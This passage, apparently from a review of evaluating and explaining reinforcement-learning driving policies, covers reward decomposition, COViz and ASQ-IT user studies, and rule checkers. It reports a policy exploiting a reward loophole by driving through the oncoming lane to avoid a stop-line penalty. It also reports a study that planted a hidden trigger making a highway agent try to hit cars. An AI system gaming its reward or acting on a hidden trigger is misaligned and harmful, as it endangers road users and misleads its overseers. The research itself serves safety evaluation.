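The researchers also reviewed 110 red-light violations by one of the policies and found a loophole in the reward. In about 84%, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes but the training simulator didn't. In the other 16%, the policy drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The training simulator penalized crossing the stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy avoided the penalty. An extra penalty for driving through the junction on red would close the loophole. But the reward may not be the whole explanation. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow used a very similar reward,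 and its policy ran very few red lights.

Some of the policy's habits were not specifically rewarded. When the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes in time in 127 of 128 scenes. For right turns it usually moved over almost immediately, but for left turns it waited until 1 to 3 seconds before the turn. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in only 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Engineers could measure each of these behaviors in the next version of the policy.

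Software can do part of this review if the rules are precise. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) checks a policy against individual rules of the UK Highway Code under different conditions. A version trained by imitation kept a safe following distance 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the scenario. After reinforcement learning with explicit traffic rules, the policy gave way correctly in every condition tested. But a rule checker finds only violations of written rules, so it would have missed the late lane changes before left turns unless a rule covered them.

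### Explaining behavior by its reward

The stop-sign and red-light cases make sense once we know what the policy was rewarded for. The link between reward and behavior is unusually easy to study in the Tartu policies because their inputs include the weights of most reward terms. During training, each vehicle received its own random weight between 0 and 1 for the collision penalty. In 49% of collisions between vehicles, one vehicle had a weight below 0.1, although fewer than a fifth of random pairs would include such a vehicle.

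Most policies don't receive their reward weights, but a DQN agent can learn a separate value estimate for each part of the reward. This is called reward decomposition. Suppose an agent receives reward for speed, for changing lanes and for driving in the right-hand lane, and makes these estimates:

| Action | Speed | Changing lanes | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
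| Change left | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The agent chooses "faster" because that action's advantages for speed and for the right-hand lane, 2 points each, outweigh the 3 points lost by not changing lanes. Comparing two actions this way avoids the mistake of reading a predicted reward as the reason for a choice. But it doesn't show which observations produced the estimates, and the estimates may be wrong.

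Such explanations may suit the way people think. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learning how a robot behaves often reasoned about costs and trade-offs, and this reasoning helped them learn the policy. When a vehicle's reward is unknown, *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) infers one from recorded behavior, using three real driving datasets.

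### What people learn from explanations

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested reward decomposition on members of the public, together with their own method, COViz. COViz shows a video of what happened after the agent's chosen action and overlays what would have happened after its second choice. In both versions, the agent then follows its normal policy for several steps. COViz picks the scenes where the two futures differ most in estimated value.

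The researchers trained three DQN agents in highway-env with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and using the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent, then answered questions such as whether the agent prioritized speed or changing lanes. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation. In the second, each of 49 participants saw three types, one per agent.

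| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies. Amitai and colleagues say each method alone also beat guessing. That would require more than two possible answers, because guessing between two components would be right half the time.

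People's opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, although the combination gave the best results. In the first study, the group that saw only the video gave the highest average satisfaction rating and had the fewest correct answers, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

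The studies asked participants which reward an agent valued more, but didn't ask them to predict its next action. Someone who knows that an agent prefers speed to changing lanes can't predict from that alone whether it will brake when another car cuts in. In an earlier experiment, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward decomposition also helped participants judge an agent's preferences, but adding selected clips of the agent's behavior brought no overall improvement.

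*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) came closer to testing whether people can find a driving habit. Its system lets users search recorded drives for a situation, such as the car starting in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ending in lane 4. The researchers planted a fault in a highway agent that made it try to hit other cars when it was in lane 2 and directly above another vehicle on the screen. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault, guessed the trigger and then tried to check their guess. Eight used the search system, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which automatically selects clips of important moments. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3.

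| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the first guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger by the end | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Three HIGHLIGHTS users abandoned the correct answer for a more general one, and participants complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. The groups are too small to establish which system is better, and they started at different levels. But because the fault was planted, the study has a known right answer, which most user studies of explanations lack.

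Newer studies of driving explanations often measure preference instead. For *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers compared two models' explanations of driving scenes and chose the more useful, accurate and trustworthy one. They clearly preferred UniDrive's, but the study didn't test whether those explanations helped them anticipate a car's behavior. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses a more demanding test. In ten driving scenarios, an evaluator predicts a vehicle's goal and next action with and without an explanation.

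People can like explanations that don't help them. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that the effects of explanations vary and can run counter to objective performance. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an agent on a task other than driving. Those who received no explanations did slightly better, though the difference wasn't significant. A more direct test for driving policies would be to pause new drives just before a lane change or hard braking and ask people what the car will do next. A control group would watch the same training clips without explanations.
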